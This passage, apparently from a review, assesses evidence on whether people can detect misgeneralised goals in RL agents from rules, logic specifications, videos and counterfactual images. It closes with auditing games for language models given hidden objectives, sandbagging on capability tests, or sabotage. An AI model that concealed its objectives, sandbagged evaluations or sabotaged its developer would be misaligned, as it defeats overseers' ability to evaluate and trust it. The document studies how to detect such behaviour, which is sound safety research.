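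Kohler and colleagues later found the same dependence in their own Pong program, where one of the six conditions tests the opponent's height. They knew what to look for because some of them had worked on the earlier study. They fixed the problem by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in that line of code. The program then played the original game as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still.

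They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10. The policies were a set of polynomial equations, a long list of numerical rules, a short list of logical rules, and the Python program, which still used the opponent's height. The Python program got the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust, even though it tests the position of the wrong object. The trust question asked whether participants could check that the policy "selects the correct action for the correct reasons".

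This doesn't prove they missed the fault. The instructions said they did not have to read the policies carefully, and someone who noticed the fault might reasonably have given a high rating because the program made it easy to check. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't include a question about whether anything was wrong with the policies. All four policies refer to the opponent, so the researchers could have asked which object each agent should not rely on and scored the answers.

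Rules can also help reveal a wrong goal when they leave out something important to the intended task. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. Kohler and colleagues noticed that divers were not among the most influential quantities in a small Seaquest program, and they saw the agent fighting sharks when they watched it play. In a larger program, adding one rule at the top to send the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board raised the share of runs with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. The agent had learned to do what was rewarded, so anyone who read the reward function could have found the problem without an explanation.

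The remaining case comes from Marton and colleagues, who trained SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to reach the goal or to get around the lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava to random places, the agent got stuck. After they trained it again on random layouts, it solved those too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the same case, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

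Marton and colleagues read the tree themselves, and they had chosen DistShift because its designers made it to test for misgeneralisation. Moving the goal would have exposed the fault in the networks as well, and it is a natural first test for anybody who knows that the goal never moved in training. Marton and colleagues argue that finding the fault in a network would have required other tools or complex test cases, but they also report that the networks failed on the random layouts in the same way. Their objection that copied trees often lose information may be true in general, but on DistShift both copies scored slightly higher than SYMPOL, so the rewards are no evidence that a copy would have missed the fault. An agent that gets stuck has also arguably lost its competence, much like the agent whose view Shah and colleagues turned upside down.

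These cases show that people who built an agent and know its environment well can find a fault by reading its rules. In at least one case, they weren't looking for the fault they found. The cases don't provide a hit rate or a false alarm rate, and none of the three studies compared readers who had the rules with readers who had only watched the agent. In the closest evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that tree-based explanations helped people predict an agent's next move, which is not the same as detecting its goal.

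### Can people tell what a set of rules allows?

A reader who has perfectly accurate rules still has to work out whether an agent that follows them will do what its designers want. Researchers have tested this step with formulas in temporal logic, which make statements about what happens over time. In signal temporal logic, G[0,20] means "at every step from 0 to 20" and F[0,20] means "at some step from 0 to 20". For example, an invented formula for an agent that has to fetch a flag might be

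G[0,20](distance to nearest opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag)

The formula means that the agent must never get within one square of an opponent during the first 20 steps and must reach the flag within that time. Many different sequences of moves can satisfy it.

Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none of them had tested it on people other than their own authors. They then ran such a test with 62 adults. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each case consisted of a starting position and a specification, and the participant chose one of three answers:

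- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Participants first learned the rules of the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. They were paid for each correct answer. The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

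Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, and approving everything would score about 50%, because half the specifications were valid. This scoring is stricter than an audit requires, because it counts rejecting a bad specification for the wrong reason as an error, even though an auditor who did the same would still have flagged a bad agent. Participants therefore approved or rejected correctly at least 45% of the time, and possibly much more often.

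The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average accuracy. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that let blue lose, and both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. Participants had a high threshold for flagging a problem, which is a bad tendency in someone looking for wrong goals. There was an extra way to be wrong about a bad specification, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because valid specifications also had two wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula and had only two possible answers. Accuracy was higher in that data, but in two of the three rounds people had more trouble recognising a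 mismatch than a match.

One likely reason is that people look for a plan that wins and stop when they find one. The invented formula above never requires the player to carry the flag home, so an agent could satisfy it and then wait beside the flag forever. A reader who imagines a player avoiding the opponents, taking the flag and carrying it home can miss this flaw. To notice it, the reader has to search for a plan that satisfies the formula but fails to win.

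The specification's format didn't significantly affect accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. This suggests that the symbols weren't the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones. All the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and rules taken from a real agent could easily be much longer.

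People who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, scored only modestly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who rated themselves familiar were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. These results show that an expert's confidence is a poor reason to accept that an agent is sound. They don't rule out that people could learn to check specifications well, because the group of 13 was small and formal methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand.

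#### What might help

Siu and colleagues suggest three changes to how researchers present specifications to people. Researchers could ask people which of several specifications is valid, show them examples of plans that satisfy a specification, or rewrite the specification in an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. Siu and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the training of auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers, who practise finding ways rules can be broken.

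Example plans seem the most promising for detecting wrong goals, if they are chosen well. If a program searched for a plan that satisfies the specification but still loses, the reader would see the agent waiting beside the flag instead of having to imagine it. Showing a few ordinary winning plans, however, could make the bias worse. Asking people to choose between specifications stops them from approving everything, but an auditor with a single agent has only one specification to judge.

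*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, tested whether people would do better if they learned the task through active learning, which means working with the material instead of only reading it. Participants had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three conditions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that active learning helps. The rise from 45% in the earlier study doesn't show progress either, because scores depend on the participants, the specifications and the choice of answers. Hurley and colleagues conclude that there is still no support for the claim that formal specifications are useful to human readers.

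Neither result directly measures how well people would detect wrong goals from rules. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study had a specification for every case they judged, so the study can't show how much the specifications helped. The specifications also described which plans were allowed, not what a trained agent had learned, and participants never saw an agent play. Siu and colleagues add that their participants were new to the task, did not know how often specifications were valid, and lost nothing by approving a bad one. Fear of an accident might make a real auditor more careful, though knowing that most agents are sound might make them less careful.

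### Having a program apply the rules

A program can check every rule in a tree with a thousand nodes, whereas a person may tire or assume that the tree is fine. Marton and colleagues describe VIPER's large trees as suited to systematic verification, in which a program proves whether a tree satisfies a specification. But someone still has to decide whether the specification captures what the designers want, and people found that judgement difficult in the capture-the-flag experiments.

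In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) use the reward as their test, so they don't need a full specification. Their three-step method, LEGIBLE, is based on the idea that an agent may have learned the right thing to do in one situation but not in a similar one.

The program first records 600 episodes of the agent's play and mines them for rules, which are simple conditions under which the agent nearly always takes or avoids some action. One rule from a Pac-Man agent amounts to "don't go north if there is no food to the north and a wall is in the way". The program keeps a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of states, so the rules explain only parts of the policy.

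It then generalises each rule using relations that a person has written. For Pac-Man, the relation is that rotating the whole situation by 90 degrees should also rotate the correct action, so the rule about going north produces matching rules for east, south and west. For agents that drive on simulated roads, the relations swap left with right or one nearby car with another.

Finally, the program lets the agent play while enforcing each group of related rules. The agent has to take any action a rule prescribes and can't take any action a rule forbids. If the average reward is significantly higher with the rules than without them, the program reports a weakness. Enforcing the Pac-Man rule above increased the reward. The agent had learned to avoid walls to the north in general, but for some other directions it had learned the rule only with extra conditions.

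Across six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, between 5% and 16% of these checks revealed a weakness. Tappler and colleagues compared this with enforcing random rules of similar length. Random rules revealed fewer weaknesses in eight of the eleven environments, including every Pac-Man level, but more in three of the driving tasks, where 14% to 24% of checks revealed one. The relations therefore clearly helped in Pac-Man but were less reliable in the driving tasks. The significance test also accepts some rules that raised the reward by luck, which matters most for the driving task where only 5% of checks revealed a weakness.

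Combining the successful groups of rules improved the agents. In the small Pac-Man level, the average reward rose from 1,023.6 to 1,268.9, while training the original agent for twice as long gave 1,018.4. In one highway task, the average reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8, while longer training gave 74.3. These gains suggest that many of the weaknesses were real and that more training on the same task would not have removed them.

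In principle, such a check could also expose a wrong goal. Suppose someone applied it to a CoinRun agent that runs right wherever the coin is. In training the coin is always on the right, so the program might mine the rule "if the coin is to the right, go right". A relation that swaps left and right would turn this into "if the coin is to the left, go left". On levels with a moved coin, enforcing the new rule would send the agent back for coins it had run past, and the reward would rise. The check would expose the wrong goal even though the mined rule was a false account of the agent.

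On the training levels, however, the coin is never behind the agent for long, so the new rule would hardly ever apply and the reward would stay the same. So someone has to write down the relation between left and right and also include levels with a moved coin. The relation is easier to think of than the levels, because symmetries are often obvious even to someone with no wrong goal in mind.

LEGIBLE also depends on the reward measuring what the designers want. If it doesn't, the method could make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that she earns more reward by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. LEGIBLE would discard a rule that sent her up to the joey, because it would lower the reward, and would count a rule that made her punch more efficiently as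 an improvement.

Even when the reward is right, a higher score shows only that the agent could have done better. The agent may have the right goal but lack some skill, like the Pac-Man agent that sometimes walks into walls, or it may be skilful but pursue a different goal. A person has to read the rules that raised the score to tell which is true. This is a narrower task than judging a whole policy, because the program has already picked out a few rules that the agent was breaking and shown that breaking them lowered its score.

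## Human tests with videos, saliency maps and counterfactual images

Most agents that play from images contain no rules to read, so researchers show people videos, saliency maps or counterfactual images. Several teams have tested these explanations on people, using tasks fairly similar to detecting a wrong goal.

### Matching explanations to goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues asked people directly what an agent was trying to do. They trained one Ms. Pacman agent for each of four goals:

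- eating dots, with a reward of 1 per dot
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that turn blue afterwards, with a reward of 1 for each
- surviving, with a reward of 0.5 for every time step
- losing a life, with a penalty of 0.5 for every time step alive

They included the last goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player.

The 100 participants answered 16 questions each, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of an agent's decision, and the participant chose the agent's goal from the list. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

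| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Forecast rewards | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The screen, with the parts that most influenced the next move highlighted | 22.5% |

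The video was the only explanation with which participants clearly did better than guessing for all four goals. With the video, 44 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with fewer than ten with any of the other explanations. People did best on the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst on the one that ate dots (40.5%). They mistook the dot eater for the pill hunter slightly more often than they recognised it. The two agents' strategies overlap, and a short clip may not show the difference. Only 45 of about 100 answers were right for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, although it should have been the easiest to spot. In another 49 answers, participants thought it was hunting pills and ghosts or trying to survive.

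The forecasts look better than they are because one goal raises their average accuracy. Accuracy was 50.5% for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the only agent whose forecasts had a minus sign, and averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

Participants who saw descriptions of the next action also did well on one goal, with 46.5% of their answers correct for the surviving agent. But people often chose survival regardless of the agent, including in about a third of the questions about the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that participants preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, people assumed the goal they would expect of a normal player when they learned little from the explanation.

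With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For instance, 37 answers said that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues conclude that people and neural networks differ in which parts of the screen they treat as important for a goal. That may be true, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because random guessing would make the most popular answer wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). It is safer to conclude that the maps gave people no usable information about the goal. We can't tell from the experiment whether the maps were inaccurate, as saliency maps sometimes are, or accurate but unhelpful.

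The best-performing explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour. Because the study had no condition without an explanation, nobody knows whether people would have done as well with an ordinary clip of the same length. The clips also came from the agent's training, where a misgeneralised goal like the CoinRun agent's isn't visible.

The list of goals also made the task easier, but nearly half the answers were wrong even with both the video and the list. People who had to think of the goal themselves would probably do worse.

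### Confidence and self-rated understanding

Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. Across all four explanations, about 37% of the 182 "very confident" answers were right, compared with 35% of all answers, so the highest confidence rating barely predicted whether an answer was right.

The video was an exception, as accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. This leaves out five answers marked "very unconfident", four of which were right. With descriptions of the next action, 20.8% of "very confident" answers were right, compared with 28.6% of "unconfident" ones, but there were few enough answers that this difference could be chance. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 answers, and 23.9% of those were right. People could therefore tell roughly when a video had helped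 them, but with a description or a saliency map they were often confident in answers that were no more accurate than guesses.

After each block of questions, participants also rated how easily they could identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation. The average ratings for understanding, out of 5, were 3.56 for the video, 3.50 for the next action, 3.23 for the saliency map and 3.01 for the forecast rewards. The video and the next action received similar ratings, although participants' accuracy with them differed by 24 percentage points. The forecasts had the lowest rating despite producing the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose explanations by these ratings would keep the sentences about the next action and drop the forecasts.

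Careless participants could explain some of this, since their answers would weaken any link between confidence and accuracy. The survey tested comprehension but had no later attention checks, and several people said they found the task or the explanations confusing. Participants who spent more time overall did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.325). But carelessness can't explain all of it, because the same people's confidence did rise with their accuracy when they watched videos.

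### Edited images that exposed a blind agent

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* reports the best result for any explanation in these studies. Olson and colleagues gave people edited Space Invaders screenshots, each meant to show the smallest change that would make the agent take a different action.

To make such an image, their program starts from z₀, a compressed version of the agent network's internal activity for the current screen. It picks another action a′ and looks for a nearby point z that makes the agent likely to take that action, by minimising

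‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | z))

The first term grows as z moves away from the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. Another network then generates a game screen that matches z. Participants saw the original screen, the edited one, and a version with the differences highlighted.

The flawed agent could not see its own ship, because Olson and colleagues had masked the part of the screen where the ship moves. They trained it for 160 million steps, compared with 50 million for the normal agent, until the two scored about equally well. Moving the ship could not change what the flawed agent did, so there was no reason for the edits to move it, and the ship never moved in that agent's images.

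Sixty people without machine learning expertise took part, in two groups of 30. After watching one game by each agent, they said which agent was malfunctioning and which object it couldn't see. They answered again after studying explanations of ten scenes per agent. One group saw the edited images and the other saw nearest neighbours. These are real screens, picked from 25 million stored ones, where the network's activity was similar but the agent acted differently.

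| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked it after | Also named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody had identified the flaw from the games alone. Guessing would get both answers right 12.5% of the time, so the nearest neighbours barely helped.

The comparison between the two groups is more convincing than the change within each group, which could partly reflect the extra work. The gap between 27 and 14 is much too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 19 to 14 with nearest neighbours could be (p = 0.14). The paper's counts contradict one passage, which says that the nearest-neighbour images significantly helped people pick the flawed agent.

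The nearest neighbours were real screens from the game, but they often differed from the original screen in many ways. Some had extra aliens, and some showed a game that had just restarted. The ship was often in a different place, which hid the flaw. The edited images changed fewer things but looked less real. In a separate study, their average realism rating was 4.00 out of 6, compared with 4.97 for genuine screens.

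The counterfactual images were also mostly inaccurate. Huber and colleagues later fed images made with this method back to the two Space Invaders agents, and the agents took the intended action in only 18% and 17% of cases. An image meant to show when an agent would move right, for example, usually showed a screen on which it would do something else. People succeeded anyway, apparently because they noticed that the ship changed in one agent's images but not in the other's, which was a correct clue to the flaw.

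This is a real case of an explanation with low fidelity and high uplift, but relying on such explanations is risky. The pattern helped because the agent's flaw was that it ignored an object. If the agent had detected every object but pursued the wrong goal, a reader would have needed images that accurately showed how each change affected its behaviour.

### Which rewards an agent values

Huber and colleagues tested edited images on a task closer to detecting a wrong goal. They trained three Pacman agents on different rewards, so that one mainly chased blue ghosts, one went for power pills, and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five scenes for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one.

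The new images came from a program that translates one kind of picture into another, as other programs turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. It sorts screens by the action the agent takes in them, then learns to turn a "go left" screen into a "go right" screen without changing the rest of the image. The Pacman agents took the intended action in 46% to 59% of these images, compared with 20% to 28% of images from the older method.

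Out of three points, the control group averaged 0.80, the group with the older images 1.18, and the group with the new images 1.65. The last group scored significantly higher than both others. This is better evidence that the new images help than a comparison with guessing would be. However, the groups were small and not perfectly matched, and even the best group missed nearly half the points.

Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The images made no significant difference in this task. Huber and colleagues explain that a person also has to know the game well enough to judge a strategy. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. An auditor could likewise understand an agent's strategy and still misjudge its consequences.

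The edited images didn't make people more satisfied either. The control group rated the unedited scenes 3.77 out of 5 on average, while the group with the older images gave 3.20. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

An earlier saliency study that Huber and colleagues cite used a similar task and included a control condition that the Ms. Pacman study lacks, in which people saw important scenes without saliency maps. People who saw important scenes with the maps did no better. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that ordinary readers can't identify an agent's goal from a saliency map.

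### Finding the cause of a failure

When an agent visibly fails, the person reading an explanation already knows that something is wrong and has to find out what. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested explanations for this task with 70 people. Their agents had learned to make coffee in a small simulated world, with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't work out the answer from common sense. After training, the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents failed.

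The explanation comes from a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second world model to run backwards. Given the action the agent should have taken and the situation that would have followed, it generates an image of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action.

All participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. The explanation group was right 64.9% of the time and the control group 26.5%, with no significant difference in the time they took. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't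 need, which 27.0% of the explanation group and 3.0% of the control group identified.

This is a large effect with a proper control group, but the task suits the explanation very well. Singh and colleagues deliberately made the agents brittle, and the agents trained in a world that never changed. The backward model learned from the same world, so its pictures tend to show how things looked before anyone tampered with them. Participants could find the cause by comparing the two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped the control group just as much.

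People who saw the pictures also reported significantly more trust, although they had just watched the agent fail four times. The extra trust did no harm in this experiment because nobody had to decide whether to use the agent.

### Choosing which situations to show

A video can show only a few situations, and which ones it shows can determine whether the viewer notices a fault. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with an agent that people were trying to improve. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and wasted time. Participants corrected its moves in five rounds. After each round, the system offered a new policy, selected from a ready-made set as the best match for the corrections.

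Some of these updates made the agent worse. To help people judge them, Solomon and colleagues showed the old and new policies side by side. One group watched both policies on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison. The analysis covers 280 people in all.

When an update was harmful on average over 18 boards, people who had watched the same board again made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who had watched the most revealing board. The second group was no worse at recognising good updates, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Average satisfaction was nearly the same in both groups (4.98 and 4.90 out of 7).

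The result with the same board illustrates how a wrong goal can stay hidden. The system picked each new policy because it matched the person's corrections on that board, so the policy would tend to look good there whatever it did elsewhere.

There are two problems with applying this result to an audit. First, the system adopted updates automatically for the control group, so the study doesn't measure how well people judge updates without a demonstration. That group's "correct" choices only reflect how often updates helped (65% of the time over all boards). Second, the program had to score both policies on the true goal to find the most revealing board. An auditor who could do that in shifted states would already know which policy was worse. A more realistic test would pick boards where the policies act differently, which requires no score, and let the viewer judge which behaviour is right.

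#### Starting from unusual places

With a single agent there is no second policy to compare. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead show what the agent does from a wide range of starting points:

1. Let the agent act in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Hand control to a second policy, which moves the agent somewhere it rarely goes.
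3. Give control back to the agent and record what it does from there.
4. Show people these recordings.

Steering the agent suits shifted states because a well-trained agent tends to repeat the same path. If it always starts in the top left room of a building and walks straight to the goal, no selection of its ordinary runs will show what it does in the other rooms. Steering also guarantees that the agent can reach the situation, which is harder to ensure when someone places it at an arbitrary point.

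In the experiment, people watched ten videos of an agent in a grid with four rooms. They then saw the agent in a room where it did badly and picked its real behaviour from three clips. People who had seen videos from unusual starting points were right 36.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who had seen runs containing moments when the agent strongly preferred one action were right 14.6% of the time, and those who had seen random runs from the usual room were right 4% of the time.

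Each group had only ten people, but 4% is so far below the 33.3% expected from guessing that the ordinary videos must have misled them. One of the wrong clips always showed a success, and Frost and colleagues noticed that participants tended to assume an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. The varied videos seem to have corrected that assumption without teaching people what the agent would do instead. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from a given position, accuracy was 63% to 69% in all conditions, with no significant differences.

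The method is also limited as a test for goal misgeneralisation, because it can take the agent anywhere in the training environment but can't change the environment itself. In CoinRun, the second policy could move the agent around a level, but the coin would still be next to the right-hand wall. Frost and colleagues expect their videos to remain informative after a small change, such as a missing piece of wall, if the agent reacts as though nothing had changed. But testing for a wrong goal in CoinRun requires seeing how the agent reacts to a misplaced coin, and someone would have to edit the level to show that.

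### Using explanations to test a learned reward

Explanations could reveal a wrong goal without any shifted states. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) applies this idea to programs that infer a reward function from examples of better and worse behaviour. For example, a car's training data might show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never include a dog on its own. The program might learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for every object on the road, since all four rules fit the data.

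A tester picks an ordinary situation from the data, such as a person with two dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward. The program lists how much each feature contributed to the reward. If "dog" contributed almost nothing, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a stray dog, even though neither has seen that case. The tester then rejects the explanation, compares it with the explanation for another candidate reward, and says which is closer to the right reasoning. The program drops the candidate rewards that conflict with this feedback.

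A reward that is a weighted sum of features can be written as R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of situation s and w holds their weights. The gradient of this reward with respect to the features is w, so a single correct gradient from the tester determines the whole reward. If the tester only compares pairs of explanations, each comparison rules out about half the remaining candidates on average, and seven comparisons rule out over 99%. This assumes that the explanations point in random directions and that the tester never makes a mistake.

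In this method, a saliency map shows only the size of each weight. The tester can see from it that dogs matter, but not whether the car gains or loses reward for hitting one. With d features, up to 2ᵈ combinations of plus and minus signs fit the same map, or up to 32 for five features.

Mahmud and colleagues ran simulations in five environments. One was modelled on CoinRun, with coins and enemies whose colours changed after training. The table gives the average reward in the test environments when the program learned from comparisons between explanations.

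| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients helped in every task. Saliency maps worked well when the program only had to learn which feature mattered, but with the dogs they made the result much worse than giving no explanation. More examples of behaviour could not replace explanations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples for the simple rewards and 1,024 for the complex ones, because further examples had the same gaps.

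The paper doesn't report any tests with human testers. Its results show how much a tester could learn from the explanations if they always judged them correctly, and the Ms. Pacman results give reason to doubt that people would do nearly as well. The tests also used 64 comparisons for simple rewards and 256 for complex ones, which is a lot of careful work for one person.

The method checks the reward a program has learned, but an agent can still learn the wrong goal from the right reward, as the CoinRun agents did. Passing such a test would rule out one source of wrong goals, though researchers would still have to test the agent trained on that reward.

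### Single actions and long-run behaviour

The six studies with human participants differ so much that their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Source of the fault or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Pick one of four goals | Guessing | Different rewards |
| Olson and colleagues | Pick the flawed agent of two | Earlier answers; nearest neighbours | Hidden ship |
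| Huber and colleagues | Pick the objects an agent values | Same scenes without edits | Different rewards |
| Singh and colleagues | Name the cause of a failure | Same video and snapshots | Changed surroundings |
| Solomon and colleagues | Accept or reject an update | Other boards; no demonstration | Different preferences |
| Frost and colleagues | Recognise behaviour in a new room | Videos from the usual room | Training from one room |

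None of these studies tested people on an agent with a misgeneralised goal, such as the CoinRun agent. Frost and colleagues come closest to the kind of change in environment that could reveal one, but their agent mostly fails in the new room rather than pursuing a wrong goal.

In the Ms. Pacman study, the two explanations that covered the agent's future did better than the two that covered only its next action. We would expect this because a reader who is shown only the next action has to imagine the later ones, which can hold much more evidence about the goal. Suppose each move is 1.2 times as likely if the agent has goal A as if it has goal B. One move barely helps to tell the goals apart, but 20 moves favour goal A by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, if each adds independent evidence.

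The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. The comparison covered only four explanations, which differed in format as well as in how far into the future they extended. Most of the forecasts' advantage came from the minus sign, so the evidence comes largely from one kind of video. Edited images also explain single decisions, and they helped people in two studies. However, people saw several of these images per agent, each with a different change to the scene, so they could work out what the agent responded to in general.

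A longer video doesn't help viewers tell two goals apart when both call for the same moves, as they do on the CoinRun training levels. The factor is then about 1 at each step, however long the video lasts. A viewer would learn more from a few seconds of a CoinRun agent running past a misplaced coin than from an hour of training footage. In Solomon and colleagues' study, all participants who saw a demonstration watched complete runs, and their success with harmful updates still depended heavily on the board.

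## Audits of language models with hidden behaviours

An auditor of a language model usually has no list of possible goals, and must use some tools and limited time to work out whether anything is wrong with the model. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors do this. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The behaviour may be a habit, such as flattering every user, or an objective that the model pursues but doesn't disclose. Because the team knows what it planted, it can compare how often auditors succeed with and without a particular tool.

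### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then ran a game in which four teams tried to find the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

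The successful teams had tools for reading the model's internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but these were only one of several techniques in the game. The result therefore shows that people with such tools can find a concealed objective, but not how much the tools helped. Measuring that would take many more than four teams, with equal skill and equal access to everything except the tools. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the same teams would have raised a false alarm.

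In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from sound ones. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, and it matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that were sound. To mislead the auditors, it also gave three of the five a harmless oddity, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models.

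| Model | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Sandbags on one test, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Sound, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Sound, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Sound, looks larger than it is | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, they were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and that was the model that sandbagged on many tests. If a probability above 50% counts as a flag, their hit rate was 50% in both phases, and their false alarm rate fell from 100% to 67%.

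In the first phase, the auditors relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and this evidence misled them. The harmless oddities looked suspicious, while the sandbagging models' mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model. The auditors also had probes, simple classifiers that score a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives. The auditors didn't know how far to trust the probes and gave them little weight, although relying on them would have somewhat improved the auditors' predictions.

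Training was the most useful source of evidence. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability on that test. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The auditors also ran out of time to try it on every model and test. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that with more time, the auditors would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared one of the models that weren't sandbagging.

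In another test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the AI company Anthropic and flagged neither of the two sound ones. However, these three models had not learned to conceal their sabotage. The two tests differ in many ways, but concealment and sound models that were deliberately misleading probably explain much of the difference in results.

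Auditing games with human players are slow and hard to repeat. Taylor and colleagues say that their final game, in which one team spent up to 240 person-hours judging five models, produced too little data to estimate detection rates. Once auditors learn a model's hidden behaviour, they can't audit that model again with a different tool, so comparing twelve tools would require a new team for each, or new models that are equally hard to audit.

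An AI auditor can start each audit afresh, so researchers have begun to use investigator agents, language models given tools and told to find another model's hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. This agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### What the tools return

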